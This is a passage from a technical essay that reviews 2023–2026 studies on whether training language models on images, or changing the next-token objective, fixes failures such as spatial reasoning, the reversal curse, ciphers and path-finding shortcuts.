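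Researchers get such pairs in two ways. Some train both networks from scratch, which lets them control nearly everything but takes so much compute that the networks are small. Others compare a finished language model with a vision-language model built on it. This takes little compute and covers models that people use, but the vision-language model has had more training, often on a mixture that its developers haven't fully described. In both cases, the network trained on images needs extra computation to process them and is usually trained on more text too, because most images come with captions.

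### The same text with and without pictures

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, came close to changing only the data. They trained networks of six sizes, using from 71 million to 3 billion parameters for each token, on 250 billion tokens of text. Some runs added 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens from captioned web images and documents that mix pictures with text. The objective stayed the same because the loss counted only text tokens. The networks took the pictures as input but were not trained to predict them.

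The table compares text-only runs with runs that had the full 75 billion extra tokens. All the questions are in writing. SpatialEval, one of the 16 tests in the average, measures spatial reasoning.

| Parameters used per token | 16 text tests, text only | 16 text tests, with images | SpatialEval, text only | SpatialEval, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 22.8% | 22.3% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
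| 128 million | 25.0% | 24.7% | 27.9% | 30.2% |
| 340 million | 30.4% | 30.2% | 26.4% | 32.4% |
| 590 million | 33.6% | 34.3% | 29.9% | 38.9% |
| 874 million | 37.3% | 36.7% | 32.7% | 33.1% |
| 3 billion | 44.8% | 46.0% | 36.0% | 41.4% |

The averages are about equal, so training on images neither helped nor hurt with written questions in general. Spatial questions are the exception. On two parts of SpatialEval, one about mazes and one about maps, Wu and colleagues found that images made little difference to the two smallest networks but helped the larger ones, with a gap that widened up to 3 billion parameters. Results on SpatialEval as a whole are less consistent, with a gain of 9 points at 590 million parameters and almost none at 874 million. Scores also fluctuate during training. At the second-to-last checkpoint, the largest text-only network scored 40.3% and its counterpart with images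 scored 44.3%, and both lost several points by the end. The gap at this size therefore seems real, but the scores vary too much to measure it precisely.

We would expect this result if missing grounding caused the narrowness, because mazes and maps are about space, which pictures show directly and text often leaves vague.

Extra computation or the captions could also explain the result. The networks with images used up to 30% more training computation, and the text-only networks didn't get extra text to match. The networks with images were also trained on captions, and a caption such as "a lamp to the left of a bed" teaches a little spatial language. Because the loss counted only text, all the training signal from the pictures came through words like these. Training on the captions without the pictures would show how much the pictures themselves contributed.

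Wu and colleagues also estimated how much computation the images add. To reach a given loss on text, the mixture with the most images needed about 10% less computation on text than the text-only mixture, so the image data helped a little with predicting text. But with the computation on image data included, the total is 1.3 × 0.899 ≈ 1.17 times that of the text-only mixture. A developer with a fixed amount of computation who cares only about predicting text would do better to use all of it on text.

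The captions may do harm. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 520 billion tokens of text, with or without 520 billion tokens of other material. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Adding video without written annotations slightly improved perplexity on web text compared with training on text alone. Adding captioned web images gave the worst perplexity of all the mixtures. Tong and colleagues suspect this is because captions are worded differently from ordinary prose, and in a follow-up, the captions least like the main text did the most harm. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every mixture did somewhat worse than text alone.

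Video shows how things move, fall and block one another, but training on half a trillion tokens of it hardly changed how well the network predicted text. This is evidence against the idea that a lack of visual information holds back text prediction in general. It is weaker evidence about particular skills, because perplexity averages over all tokens, and a network could get much better at sentences about mazes while that average barely changed. Tong and colleagues also changed the training objective, using diffusion for images, in which the network receives a noisy version of a picture's codes and learns to recover the clean one.

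### Pairs of released models

In earlier comparisons of released models on general text tests, training on images hurt performance more often than it helped. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) focused on knowledge of which categories things belong to. It compared seven language models with the vision-language models built on them. Each test item described a scene in words and then asked about it in more general terms. If the description mentioned a dog, the question might be whether the scene contained any mammals. To get credit, a model also had to correctly answer four versions of the question with unrelated categories, such as fruit.

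The vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs. But when the researchers asked directly whether, for example, a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs scored about the same. The internal arrangement of the categories was also nearly identical within each pair. Qin and colleagues conclude that the further training made the models better at using what they knew about categories when a question required it, but did not add to that knowledge.

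This resembles the free-listing result, where models could rate a word's link to emotion but seldom mentioned emotion unprompted. It also weakens the explanation that the models lack information, because the text-only models already had it.

The images may not explain the difference, because Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the vision-language models were also trained on more text. They suggest testing this by training language models on only the text portion of the visual data. They checked that most of the models could not answer the questions without the scene description, which rules out memorised answers. But the vision-language models may still have benefited from practice, since their training commonly includes many short questions about scenes.

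One result hinted that the content of the pictures mattered. For the pair of models with the largest gap, the vision-language model was more accurate about categories whose members look alike. The estimated effect of visual similarity was 0.52 (standard error 0.19) for that model. For the language model it was 0.23 (standard error 0.17), which is not clearly different from zero. But the two estimates are only a little more than one standard error apart, so they don't establish that similarity mattered more for the vision-language model.

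Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, report evidence that seems much stronger. They gave seven sets of written questions to two Llama 3.1 language models and to the Llama 3.2 vision models built on them. The vision models were more accurate, scoring 77.5% against 68.0% in the smaller pair and 85.5% against 78.8% in the larger. The gap was widest for questions with the most concrete words, such as "apple" rather than "justice". When asked to rate how concrete words are, the vision models also gave ratings closer to people's. We would expect this pattern if visual experience gives words part of their meaning.

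Roy and colleagues treat their comparison as an experiment that removes vision and little else, but the models probably differ in other ways. According to *Llama Herd Expands*, a DeepLearning.AI report on the models' release, Llama 3.2 responds to text exactly as Llama 3.1 does, so developers can swap one for the other. If that is right, a properly matched comparison on written questions should have found no gap. The gap of nine and a half points would then have to come from something other than visual training, such as comparing a base model with one that had further training to follow instructions, or using prompts that suited one model better.

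Two of the seven pairs in the study of categories are Llama models with the same problem. The vision-language model still did better in four of the other five.

### How drawings broke a shortcut

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on a task that requires no knowledge of the world, so the models can't have learned the answers from images. They were given long lists of made-up statements, such as "Mary lives in Paris" and "Orange is liked by John", and then asked where the person who likes oranges lives. On one written task of this kind, Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, answered 76.0% correctly, compared with 62.6% for the language model it was built from.

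To investigate, they built a small version that they could control completely. Each prompt lists coloured shapes ("red circle, green triangle"), labels each shape ("the circle is item a, the triangle is item b"), and ends with the question of which item is red. The pairings change from prompt to prompt, so the network has to find the red shape and then look up its label.

A 12-layer transformer trained on written lists of up to eight shapes became perfect at lists of that length but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. The same network was then trained further with drawings in place of the written lists, first on drawings alone and then on a mixture that was 80% text. Neither stage included more than eight shapes at a time. Afterwards, its average on the longer written lists was 69.5%, over 12 runs with three different image encoders.

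A network can solve the task in two ways. In positional binding, it notes that red was in the first pair and then fetches the shape from that pair. In what the researchers call symbolic binding, it looks for the shape that goes with red, wherever that is in the list. With up to eight shapes, both methods work perfectly, so the training loss can't favour either. With twenty shapes, the positional method needs positions in the list that the network never had to learn.

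To tell which method a network used, Buzeta and colleagues prepared pairs of prompts for which the two methods would give different answers, and copied internal activations from one prompt into the network's processing of the other. The network was binding by position if its answer then followed the copied place in the list, and symbolically if it followed the colour. In its last layer, the text-only network relied almost entirely on position, but after training on drawings it relied mostly on content.

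In a drawing, the red circle can be anywhere, and the image encoder turns the drawing into a grid of codes whose order has no fixed relation to the order of the shapes. Counting places no longer works, so the network has to match by colour. It kept matching by colour when it was given written lists again, even though counting places would have worked.

A simpler explanation is that drawings take up many tokens (a 14 × 14 grid has 196), so the network got used to longer prompts. To test this, the researchers inserted meaningless filler tokens between the pairs in the written lists. Filler alone raised the text-only network's average from 37.2% to 57.5%, nearly two thirds of the improvement that drawings produced. Filler and drawings together gave 83.6%, so drawings do more than lengthen the prompt.

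The written lists contained everything the network needed, and the drawings added no facts about the world. They changed which of two solutions the network learned, so the narrowness came from its inductive bias. A critic who saw only that a text-only model's score nearly doubled after training with drawings could easily have concluded that it had lacked grounding. This matters for how we read the other experiments, because better scores on written questions after visual training could mean either that a model had lacked grounding or that the images stopped it from relying on a shortcut.

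The maze and map results could have either cause. A maze described in words is also a long list of facts to keep track of, so a network that binds by content should do better at it whether or not it has learned what a corridor looks like.

### Blank pictures

If pictures help a model with text by supplying facts about the world, then pictures with more in them should help more. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and the University of Oxford, tests this by training networks on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of images, most without captions. The text was always the same, but the images ranged from plain coloured rectangles to real photographs. The researchers compared each network's perplexity on text with that of a network trained on the text alone.

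| Images added to the text | Change in perplexity (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Single solid colours | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video clips | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

The images with the least content helped most, and real photographs did slight harm. A plain blue rectangle contains no information about objects, gravity or rooms. Having images in the input was also not enough to produce the benefit. When a network processed the images but the image loss had a weight of zero, its results closely matched those of the text-only network.

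They explain the pattern by competition for capacity. Learning a second task improves the weights that both tasks share, but a hard second task also uses up capacity. Photographs are hard enough that the lost capacity outweighs the benefit, while plain rectangles use almost none. It is unclear why the second task helps. It could act as a kind of regularisation, meaning pressure towards solutions that fit the training data less tightly and generalise better.

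The same thing happened in the other direction. When the researchers kept the photographs the same and varied the training text, the network generated images best when the text was a made-up language in which every word is one letter repeated a few times. This language helped more than real web text did.

The networks in this experiment were fairly small (about 1.5 billion active parameters per token), and a larger one might have had enough capacity for the photographs. The changes in perplexity are also small, and nobody tested these networks on mazes. But the result provides a control that visual-training studies should include, which is to replace the photographs with solid colours. If a gain on written questions remains after the replacement, the photographs' content did not cause it.

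### Removing a visual direction

Researchers can also look inside a finished model to check whether it uses anything visual when it reads text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for ten models from six families in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*.

At each point in a text, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers took the average state for text and the average state for images, subtracted one from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction v that separates text from images. They then gave the model written questions and removed that direction from its states as it worked:

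h′ = h − (h · v) v

If h were (3, 4) and v were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). This removes the component of h along v and leaves the rest unchanged. For some models, they removed only part of that component.

Chameleon-7B is a model from Meta that handles text and images in one sequence of tokens. Removing this direction at one layer cut the model's accuracy by 27.6 points on a navigation task, which asks whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the start. Accuracy on evaluating logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. Removing random directions never produced a comparable difference. Unlike a probe, this intervention shows that the model depends on the direction when it solves navigation problems in text.

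Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on images introduced the structure behind that dependence, because applying Chameleon's direction to LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of similar design, cut the navigation score by only 2.0 points. This inference is weak. Meta trained Chameleon from scratch rather than building it from LLaMA-7B, and there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to use the same direction for the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that the directions don't carry over between model families. LLaMA-7B could have an equivalent structure along another direction, which this test would miss.

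The Qwen models make a better test, because Qwen2.5-VL grew out of a Qwen2.5 language model and the two should still share much of their internal layout. When the researchers removed the vision-language model's direction from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, spatial questions suffered 18.5 points more than the control questions did. So a model that had trained only on text already depended on something along that direction for spatial questions. In the newer Qwen3 pair, the difference was about 34 points in the language model and 30 in the vision-language model. The main change was that the intervention also cost the language model about 5 points on everything, while it left the vision-language model's control questions alone. Visual training seems to have separated an existing spatial structure more cleanly from the rest. (The contents of Qwen3's training data aren't fully public, so Qwen2.5 is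 the safer case.)

The damage isn't always limited to spatial tasks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, navigation was nearly unaffected, but accuracy dropped on questions about coloured objects. In BAGEL, a model that also generates images, the intervention cut accuracy on school arithmetic problems by 53.6 points. Long tasks that require tracking a changing state, but have no spatial content, also partly depend on the same direction.

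Removing a part can show that a model relies on it, but not that the model performs better than one that never had it. A text-only model might navigate just as well by other means. The study is therefore evidence about how vision-language models work. The Qwen2.5 result counts slightly against the missing-grounding view, because training on text alone had produced a structure used to answer spatial questions.

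### What text does for pictures

Image and text training share more than general benefits, because training on text helps a model a good deal with pictures. Tong and colleagues trained one network on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of something else. All the others did better than the first, including the one whose other 80 billion tokens were plain text. Since the total amount of training was equal, the text must have contributed something that more practice on the task did not.

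*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports similar gains. Training on up to 200 billion tokens of text in addition to 50 billion tokens of visual data improved scores on every group of visual tests, especially those that require knowledge or reading charts and documents. The researchers take this as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis, that text and images lead to a shared representation of reality. But they should be more careful, because in their own experiment with repeated letters, text that contained no representation of reality helped more than text that did, at least for generating images.

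They also tested whether a model can use a concept from one task in another. They trained networks on computer-drawn scenes of simple coloured shapes, both to draw a scene from a description and to answer questions about a scene. For one network, they removed every mention of yellow from the captions and questions but left it in the drawing task. Although that network was trained to draw yellow objects on request, it answered questions about yellow no better than a network trained without the word. The same happened with other colours and with shapes.

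Here the network had linked a word to pixels, but the link didn't help outside the task in which it was learned. The network did retain some of what it had learned, since with a little training on questions about yellow it improved faster than the network trained from scratch. Spatial relations, size and number transferred slightly better, mainly from answering questions to drawing.

This is a problem for the view that a model either has grounding or lacks it. In that network, "yellow" had limited sensorimotor grounding, at least in the sense that the word controlled the colour of what the network drew. The network's failure to use that link elsewhere looks like poor transfer, which adding a camera doesn't fix.

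### Links between words and pictures without a special objective

Wu and colleagues trained networks with 3 billion active parameters and no ready-made image encoder. A single layer cut each picture into patches and passed these on as numbers, and the only objective was to predict the text that followed. These networks are evidence against some critics' suspicion that next-token prediction is itself the obstacle, and that a system needs a dedicated objective to connect its words with what it sees.

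The networks still learned to connect the two. One of the tests, TextVQA, asks about writing that appears in photographs, such as the name on a shop sign, so it is hard to guess the answer from the question. The network with the most image data rose from 11.9% early in training to 39.7% at the end. With a third as much image data, the final score was only 13.9%. The objective was the same in both cases, so the amount of image data made the difference. (On VQAv2, a more general test, the score was already about 41% at the first checkpoint, which suggests that many of its questions are easy to guess.)

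An ordinary text objective can therefore produce links between words and pictures when the training data pair them. The links were patchy, though, and the same network scored only about 8% on chart questions and on a counting test. More data or a bigger network might well fix that, but current models also have trouble counting, as the coffee mugs in Humanity's First Exam show.

### How far this is from childhood

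Images might help most when text is scarce. A model that has read billions of sentences has probably already encountered most of what it could learn about dogs from pictures, whereas a child who has heard the word "dog" forty times learns a lot from an actual dog. If so, a benefit from images is least likely to appear in experiments with hundreds of billions of tokens.

According to the figures Pinker used against GPT-3, continuous speech is 50 million words a year. A child who listened without a break for three years would hear 150 million words, and real children hear fewer because they sleep. The networks in the maze and map comparison read 250 billion tokens, well over a thousand times as much as the child who never stopped listening.

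The gap between the model and a child is much smaller for pictures than for language. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day spends about 47 million seconds awake in three years. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* uses roughly 350 million captioned photographs, or about seven for each of those seconds. But a child's view is continuous, has no captions, and changes when the child moves or grabs something. The model therefore gets vastly more language than the child and somewhat more pictures, but its training data doesn't include the consequences of its own actions.

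We can't tell from the published checkpoints whether images help more at a child's scale. The earliest checkpoint that Wu and colleagues report comes after 25 billion tokens, more than a hundred times the child's three years of speech. By then the largest network averaged about 25% on written tests both with and without images. Roy and colleagues mention the BabyLM challenge as a step towards more realistic conditions, since researchers in it train models on amounts of text that a child could plausibly take in. A matched comparison at that scale would need the same few million sentences with and without the scenes in which someone spoke them. It would also need blank scenes as a control, because with so little text, almost any extra training might help.

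A benefit at that scale would help us understand children and efficient learning, but it would not show that a model with a thousand times more text still lacks what the scenes provide. The model may have already learned it from text, as blind people learn about colour from how others talk about it.

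## Which failures come from the next-token objective rather than from missing data?

A test of the objective has to use the same text and change only how the model is trained on it, whereas adding images changes the data. The objective can cause a failure by not rewarding a skill, as when a list of routes scored as well as a map. Even when the loss rewards a skill, training can settle on a shortcut that removes most of the loss and makes the rest hard to learn. More training on the same text might get past the shortcut, but it can't teach a skill that the loss doesn't measure.

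### Correct answers that look unlikely

Rot-13, a cipher used in online forums to hide spoilers, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The same rule decodes any message, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was likely text and only 13% when it was unlikely.

The likely sentences came from a news site, for example "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The less likely ones had odd words of the same length swapped in, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Shuffling most of the words in these produced the least likely sentences. GPT-4's mistakes tended to sound better than the right answer. When the hidden sentence was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", it wrote "Annabeth" for "Annathon" and "Prophetic Users" for "Copyright Users".

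GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so it had the information about which letters its tokens contained. The same pattern appeared when GPT-4 had to reverse the order of a list of words, a task without a cipher. It got 97% right when the correct answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not.

McCoy and colleagues predicted this from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | message) is proportional to P(message | answer) × P(answer)

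The first factor on the right measures how well the coded letters fit a candidate answer. For a perfect decoder, it is zero for every candidate except one, so the second factor, how common the answer is in writing, has no effect. A network only approximates the first factor. Suppose its approximation favours the correct sentence over a similar one by 20 to 1, but the similar one is 100 times as common. The product of the two factors then favours the wrong sentence by 5 to 1. If the approximation were accurate enough to favour the correct sentence by 2,000 to 1, the product would favour the correct sentence by 20 to 1.

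The objective is partly responsible for these rot-13 errors, because a model that predicts text has to learn which sentences are common. But preferring the likelier sentence is reasonable when the letters are uncertain, as it is on a bad phone line. The errors start with the model's poor reading of the letters, and the data may contribute to that. People presumably use rot-13 to hide ordinary sentences and seldom to hide nonsense, so a model can guess from context. McCoy and colleagues did not train a second model on the same text with a different objective, so their result can't separate these causes. A next-token predictor trained on plenty of coded gibberish might well learn to decode letter by letter.

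"Embers of Autoregression" also reports an effect that points more clearly to the data. GPT-4 was much better at rot-13 than at rot-2, which moves each letter two places. Rot-13 is about 60 times more common on the web. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it gave 457.6 rather than 490.2. The two calculations are equally hard, but people commonly write about only the first.

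In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before it answers. On the cipher, o1 scored 92% when the right answer was most likely and 47% when it was least likely. Both scores were far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was no smaller in percentage points. o1 also wrote more reasoning when the right answer was unlikely. The rarity of the task mattered less than before. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9%) about as well as from the first (100%). But a difference between common and rare tasks reappeared when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

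Rewarding o1 for correct answers therefore weakened its preference for likely text without removing it. We can't infer from this how a model would behave if it had never learned to predict text, because o1 had probably done a lot of that first. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference could enter while o1 writes out its reasoning, or when it chooses between lines of reasoning.

### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

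Newer studies measure the effect of how rare the task is, rather than how likely the answer is. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 short programming problems to solve in languages that hobbyists designed to be strange. One of these, Brainfuck, has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Programs in another, Shakespeare, look like the script of a play. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had 684,596 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare.

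The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In esoteric languages such as Brainfuck, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the documentation in the prompt and up to five rounds of feedback from running the code. Three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 points. The models clearly knew the algorithms but transferred them poorly. The cause looks like skewed training data, although the languages are also hard by design, and a person who writes good Python would struggle with Brainfuck too.

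A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models edit files and run code an unlimited number of times. GPT-5.4, which had solved at most 6.2% of the Brainfuck problems, now solved 98.8% and averaged 99.7% over four languages. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% with the same tools.

The strongest models mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly, so they could name memory cells and reuse code that worked. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 solved problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Describing the method to a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made no difference (it solved 12 problems before and after), but giving it a small library of Python helper code raised its score to 64.

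These results show that starting as a text predictor doesn't prevent a system from carrying its skills into an unfamiliar language. The best models did so by using a language they had practised as an intermediate step. They did much worse without that step, as we would expect if the amount of practice determines what a model can do directly.

### Facts that models learn in one direction

If a model's training text contains "Tom's parent is Mary" but never "Mary's child is Tom", the model may complete the first sentence correctly and still be unable to name Mary's child. Lukas Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse. It affects recall of facts stored in the weights, and a model that has the original sentence in its prompt can usually infer the reverse.

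The training loss explains why. For this sentence, it is

−log p(Tom) − log p('s parent is | Tom) − log p(Mary | Tom's parent is)

The last term rewards the step from Tom to Mary. No term contains p(Tom | Mary's child is), so the sentence does not directly reward the step from Mary to Tom. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes an earlier proof about a simplified one-layer network. In that network, training strengthens the weight from Tom to Mary but not the weight from Mary to Tom. The probability of the forward answer approaches 1, while that of the reverse answer never rises above random guessing.

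The information is in the text and, indirectly, in the trained model. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 after "Tom's parent is" and 0.01 after the same phrase with any other villager's name. We could find Mary's child by trying every name and choosing the one that makes "Mary" most likely. But nothing makes the model run this search when someone asks about Mary.

Changing the data also removes this failure, so it is not a clear case against the objective. If "Mary's child is Tom" is added to the text, a model trained with ordinary next-token prediction learns the reverse fact as easily as the forward one. Several of the remedies that researchers have tried change the data in this way, including training on reversed text and adding restated facts. Next-token prediction probably makes a model depend on the order in which people write things down. People usually write about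 a celebrity's mother by starting with the celebrity, so the skew in the data and the one-way objective both contribute to the failure.

Text diffusion models offer a way to test the effect of the objective without changing the training sentences. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random positions, using the visible text on both sides. Training on "Tom's parent is Mary" sometimes hides "Tom" and leaves "Mary" visible, so the loss rewards predicting "Tom" from "Mary". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* analyzes why these models suffer less from the reversal curse.

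The hidden-token objective can't be the whole explanation, though. Filling the gap in "___'s parent is Mary" is a different task from continuing "Mary's child is", because the missing name is in a different place and the relation has a different word. Training on the first task helps with the second only if the network handles the link between the two names in much the same way wherever they appear, which depends on its design. Masked diffusion models also differ from ordinary ones in letting each position use later tokens as well as earlier ones. The comparison therefore supports blaming left-to-right training, but the models differ in their networks as well as their objectives.

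### A shortcut through the correct answers

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan's *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) uses a puzzle in which training goes wrong even though the prompt contains everything the model needs. The puzzle is a star-shaped network of points, with one centre and several arms of equal length. The prompt lists every connection in random order and names the centre and the tip of one arm. The model has to write out the points on the way from the centre to that tip.

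A person would start at the tip and trace the arm back to the centre. During training, however, the model is given the correct earlier points when it predicts each new one, a practice called teacher forcing. Once it has the first point of the right arm, it can find each later point by following the connection onward, so only the first point requires it to use the destination.

Suppose there are five arms with four points each. A network that has learned only the look-up must guess the first point from five options, so its loss on that point is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Its loss on the other three is zero, so its average loss is only 0.58 bits per point. When it has to solve a puzzle by itself, it isn't given the correct first point. It picks an arm at random, follows it without error, and ends at the wrong tip four times out of five.

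Unlike the reversal curse, this failure does not follow from minimising the loss. A network that traced the arm back from the tip would also predict the first point correctly, so the real solution has a lower loss than the look-up. The real solution is hard to learn because, once the network predicts three of the four points by look-up, only one token per puzzle still provides a training signal for a procedure with several steps.

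If the network has to predict all four points at once from the prompt, the look-up stops working because the network isn't given an earlier point to start from. The last point is the tip named in the prompt, the one before it is the tip's only neighbour, and so on back to the centre. Predicting each point therefore gives the network some practice at tracing the arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that hiding the earlier answers this way discourages the shortcut.

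The text and the network can stay the same here, so this case counts against standard next-token training more directly than the cipher does. Specifically, it counts against training the model to predict each step with the correct earlier steps in view. Writing the solutions backwards should also help, since a path that starts at the tip involves no choice of arms, but that would change the data format and keep the usual objective.

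### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is a milder change. The model still reads the true text up to some point, but then predicts the next few tokens instead of one. Developers can discard the extra predictions after training and let the model write one token at a time as usual.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, studied how the training objective affects a network's internal map. They trained small transformers to find routes through artificial graphs of 100 points, some with random connections and some laid out like city streets. They compared the networks' internal states at pairs of moments when the next token differed but the one after it was the same. With next-token training, these states were hardly more alike than random pairs. On a scale where 1 means identical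 direction, their excess similarity over random pairs was 0.027 on random graphs and −0.005 on street graphs. Training the networks to predict two tokens raised it to about 0.21 on both.

This is roughly what a map needs, since different histories that lead to the same future should end up in similar states. But the method can also link states that should stay separate. Zhong and colleagues show this with a very small linear model that learns two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. The model learns only the steps it has seen when trained to predict one token ahead, but training it to predict two tokens ahead also strengthens the step from A to D, which never occurs. Because E comes two steps after A, and both C and D lead to E, the extra prediction rewards the model for moving from A to anything that leads to E.

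Their larger networks show signs of the same blurring. On random graphs, predicting four tokens instead of one raised the similarity between states with the same destination and the same next position from 0.29 to 0.44. It raised the similarity between states with the same destination but different next positions slightly more, from 0.11 to 0.30. On street graphs, the second similarity rose only from 0.09 to 0.12.

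Zhong and colleagues' remedy adds two terms to the loss. One brings the network's forecast of its own later internal state closer to the state it actually reaches, and the other brings the forecast closer to the network's code for the correct token. They report that this reduced impossible steps and made networks trained on Manhattan taxi rides more robust to disturbances. The earlier taxi experiments had shown that more varied routes help with detours, so changing either the data or the objective can reduce this kind of weakness. Neither result establishes which one is the cause, since the weakness may depend on both.

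### Hiding the middle of a path

Detkov and Thomson (2026) make the cleanest comparison of this kind in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 numbered states, with actions that lead from one state to another. In one type of world, "right" always undoes "left", so a network that has seen "left" lead from state 7 to state 512 could work out that "right" leads from 512 to 7. They trained networks on 95% of the transitions and tested them on the other 5%, all of which follow from the training transitions and the world's rule.

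The networks learned from short paths, such as "7, left, 512, left, 88". In ordinary training, a network sees 512 when it has to predict 88. In what Detkov and Thomson call compositional training, the network sees only "7, left, left" and has to predict the same states without being shown 512.

When the middle state was visible, networks of several designs learned all the training transitions but did no better than chance on the rest. Bigger networks, bigger worlds and longer training didn't help. When the middle state was hidden, accuracy averaged 96% across worlds that also included ones where two actions can swap order and ones where one action equals two others in sequence. This is probably because a network that is shown each intermediate state can store every transition separately, while one that has to compute the middle state internally does better if it represents states and actions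 in compatible forms.

As with the star, the text was sufficient, and the usual way of training on it caused the failure. Both versions reward the same predictions, so the experiment changes only what the network sees. It is therefore strong evidence about showing models the correct intermediate answers, but weaker evidence about prediction itself.

Compositional training had limits too. In worlds where repeating one action three, four or five times returns to the start, networks failed under both methods, even when training paths were long enough to contain the whole loop. Accuracy also fell when one unseen transition depended on another. Networks trained on two-step paths got 95% of the transitions that followed directly from the training data, 49% of those that needed one more step of inference, and 15% of those that needed two more. Training on four-step paths raised accuracy on the second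 group from 49% to 95%. The training data determined all of these answers, so the networks generalised less far than their data allowed. For the repeated action, no change the researchers tried made a difference, so inductive bias is the most likely remaining explanation.

Detkov and Thomson then took real language models of up to 4 billion weights and trained them further on facts about 512 renamed people. One version of the text named the person in the middle ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera") and the other left that person out ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). The models had to complete facts they had not seen. They got about 1% right when the text named the middle person, compared with 73% for grandparents and 45% for predecessors and successors when it left that person out.

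Both versions used ordinary next-token prediction and differed only in wording, so this is a change of data, not of objective as the paper presents it. The result favors next-token prediction, which did much better once the sentences no longer revealed the intermediate step. The grandparent score somewhat overstates the model's ability, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" almost states the answer. When the researchers removed such hints from an artificial world, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, though ordinary training scored zero with or without them.

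Neither wording helped with parents and children, the standard example of the reversal curse. A person has one predecessor in an office but may have several children, and parents in this dataset had 2.5 on average. In artificial family trees where every parent had exactly one child, compositional training reached 99%. This fell to 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, and to 3% or less when that chance was 75% or higher. So a method that can reverse one-to-one relations may do little for the other relations found in ordinary text.

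### The same failures with images and actions

If these failures came from a lack of sensory grounding, networks that learn from pictures and movement should not have them. Detkov and Thomson tested this with an agent that moved left, right, forward and back through simulated rooms. The networks received the agent's views and actions and had to predict views that followed from simple geometry, such as the fact that a step left undoes a step right.

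| Training | Left undoes right | Order of steps doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Middle view shown | 50% | 51% |
| Middle view hidden | 83% | 93% |
| No training, shifting the pixels of the current view | 41% | 44% |

Networks that saw every view along the way predicted the next view only slightly better than simply sliding the picture sideways would. When they had to name the position instead, which removes most of the help from visual similarity, their accuracy fell to chance. With the middle step hidden, accuracy was 94% and 98%. The training data included the pictures and movements in both cases, so a lack of visual input can't explain the failure. The rooms were simulated and the paths were only two steps long, but the same pattern appeared in the worlds without pictures.

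A less controlled example comes from robotics. An action-conditioned world model takes one picture of a scene and a list of commands for a robot, and generates a video predicting what the camera will see as the robot carries them out. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of seven such models with recordings of what happened. In one case, the real gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and comes up empty, but the predicted video shows it lifting the fruit.

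The models predicted the position of the robot much better than the positions of the objects it touched. On a 100-point measure of whether something is in the right place, IRASim scored 78.8 for the robot's arm and 29.1 for the objects, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. All seven models scored higher for the arm than for the objects. The commands specify where the arm will go, but where the objects go depends on contact, which the model has to infer.

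The imaginary grasp may be the same kind of error as GPT-4's "Annabeth", a likely outcome in place of the true one. The data could produce this error. In the set that Duan and colleagues collected for adapting models to one of the robots, about 20% of the attempts failed or went poorly. A model that can't tell whether the fingers will close on the fruit is right most often if it predicts success, about four times in five. In the test recordings, about 40% of attempts failed, so the same guess is wrong about twice as often.

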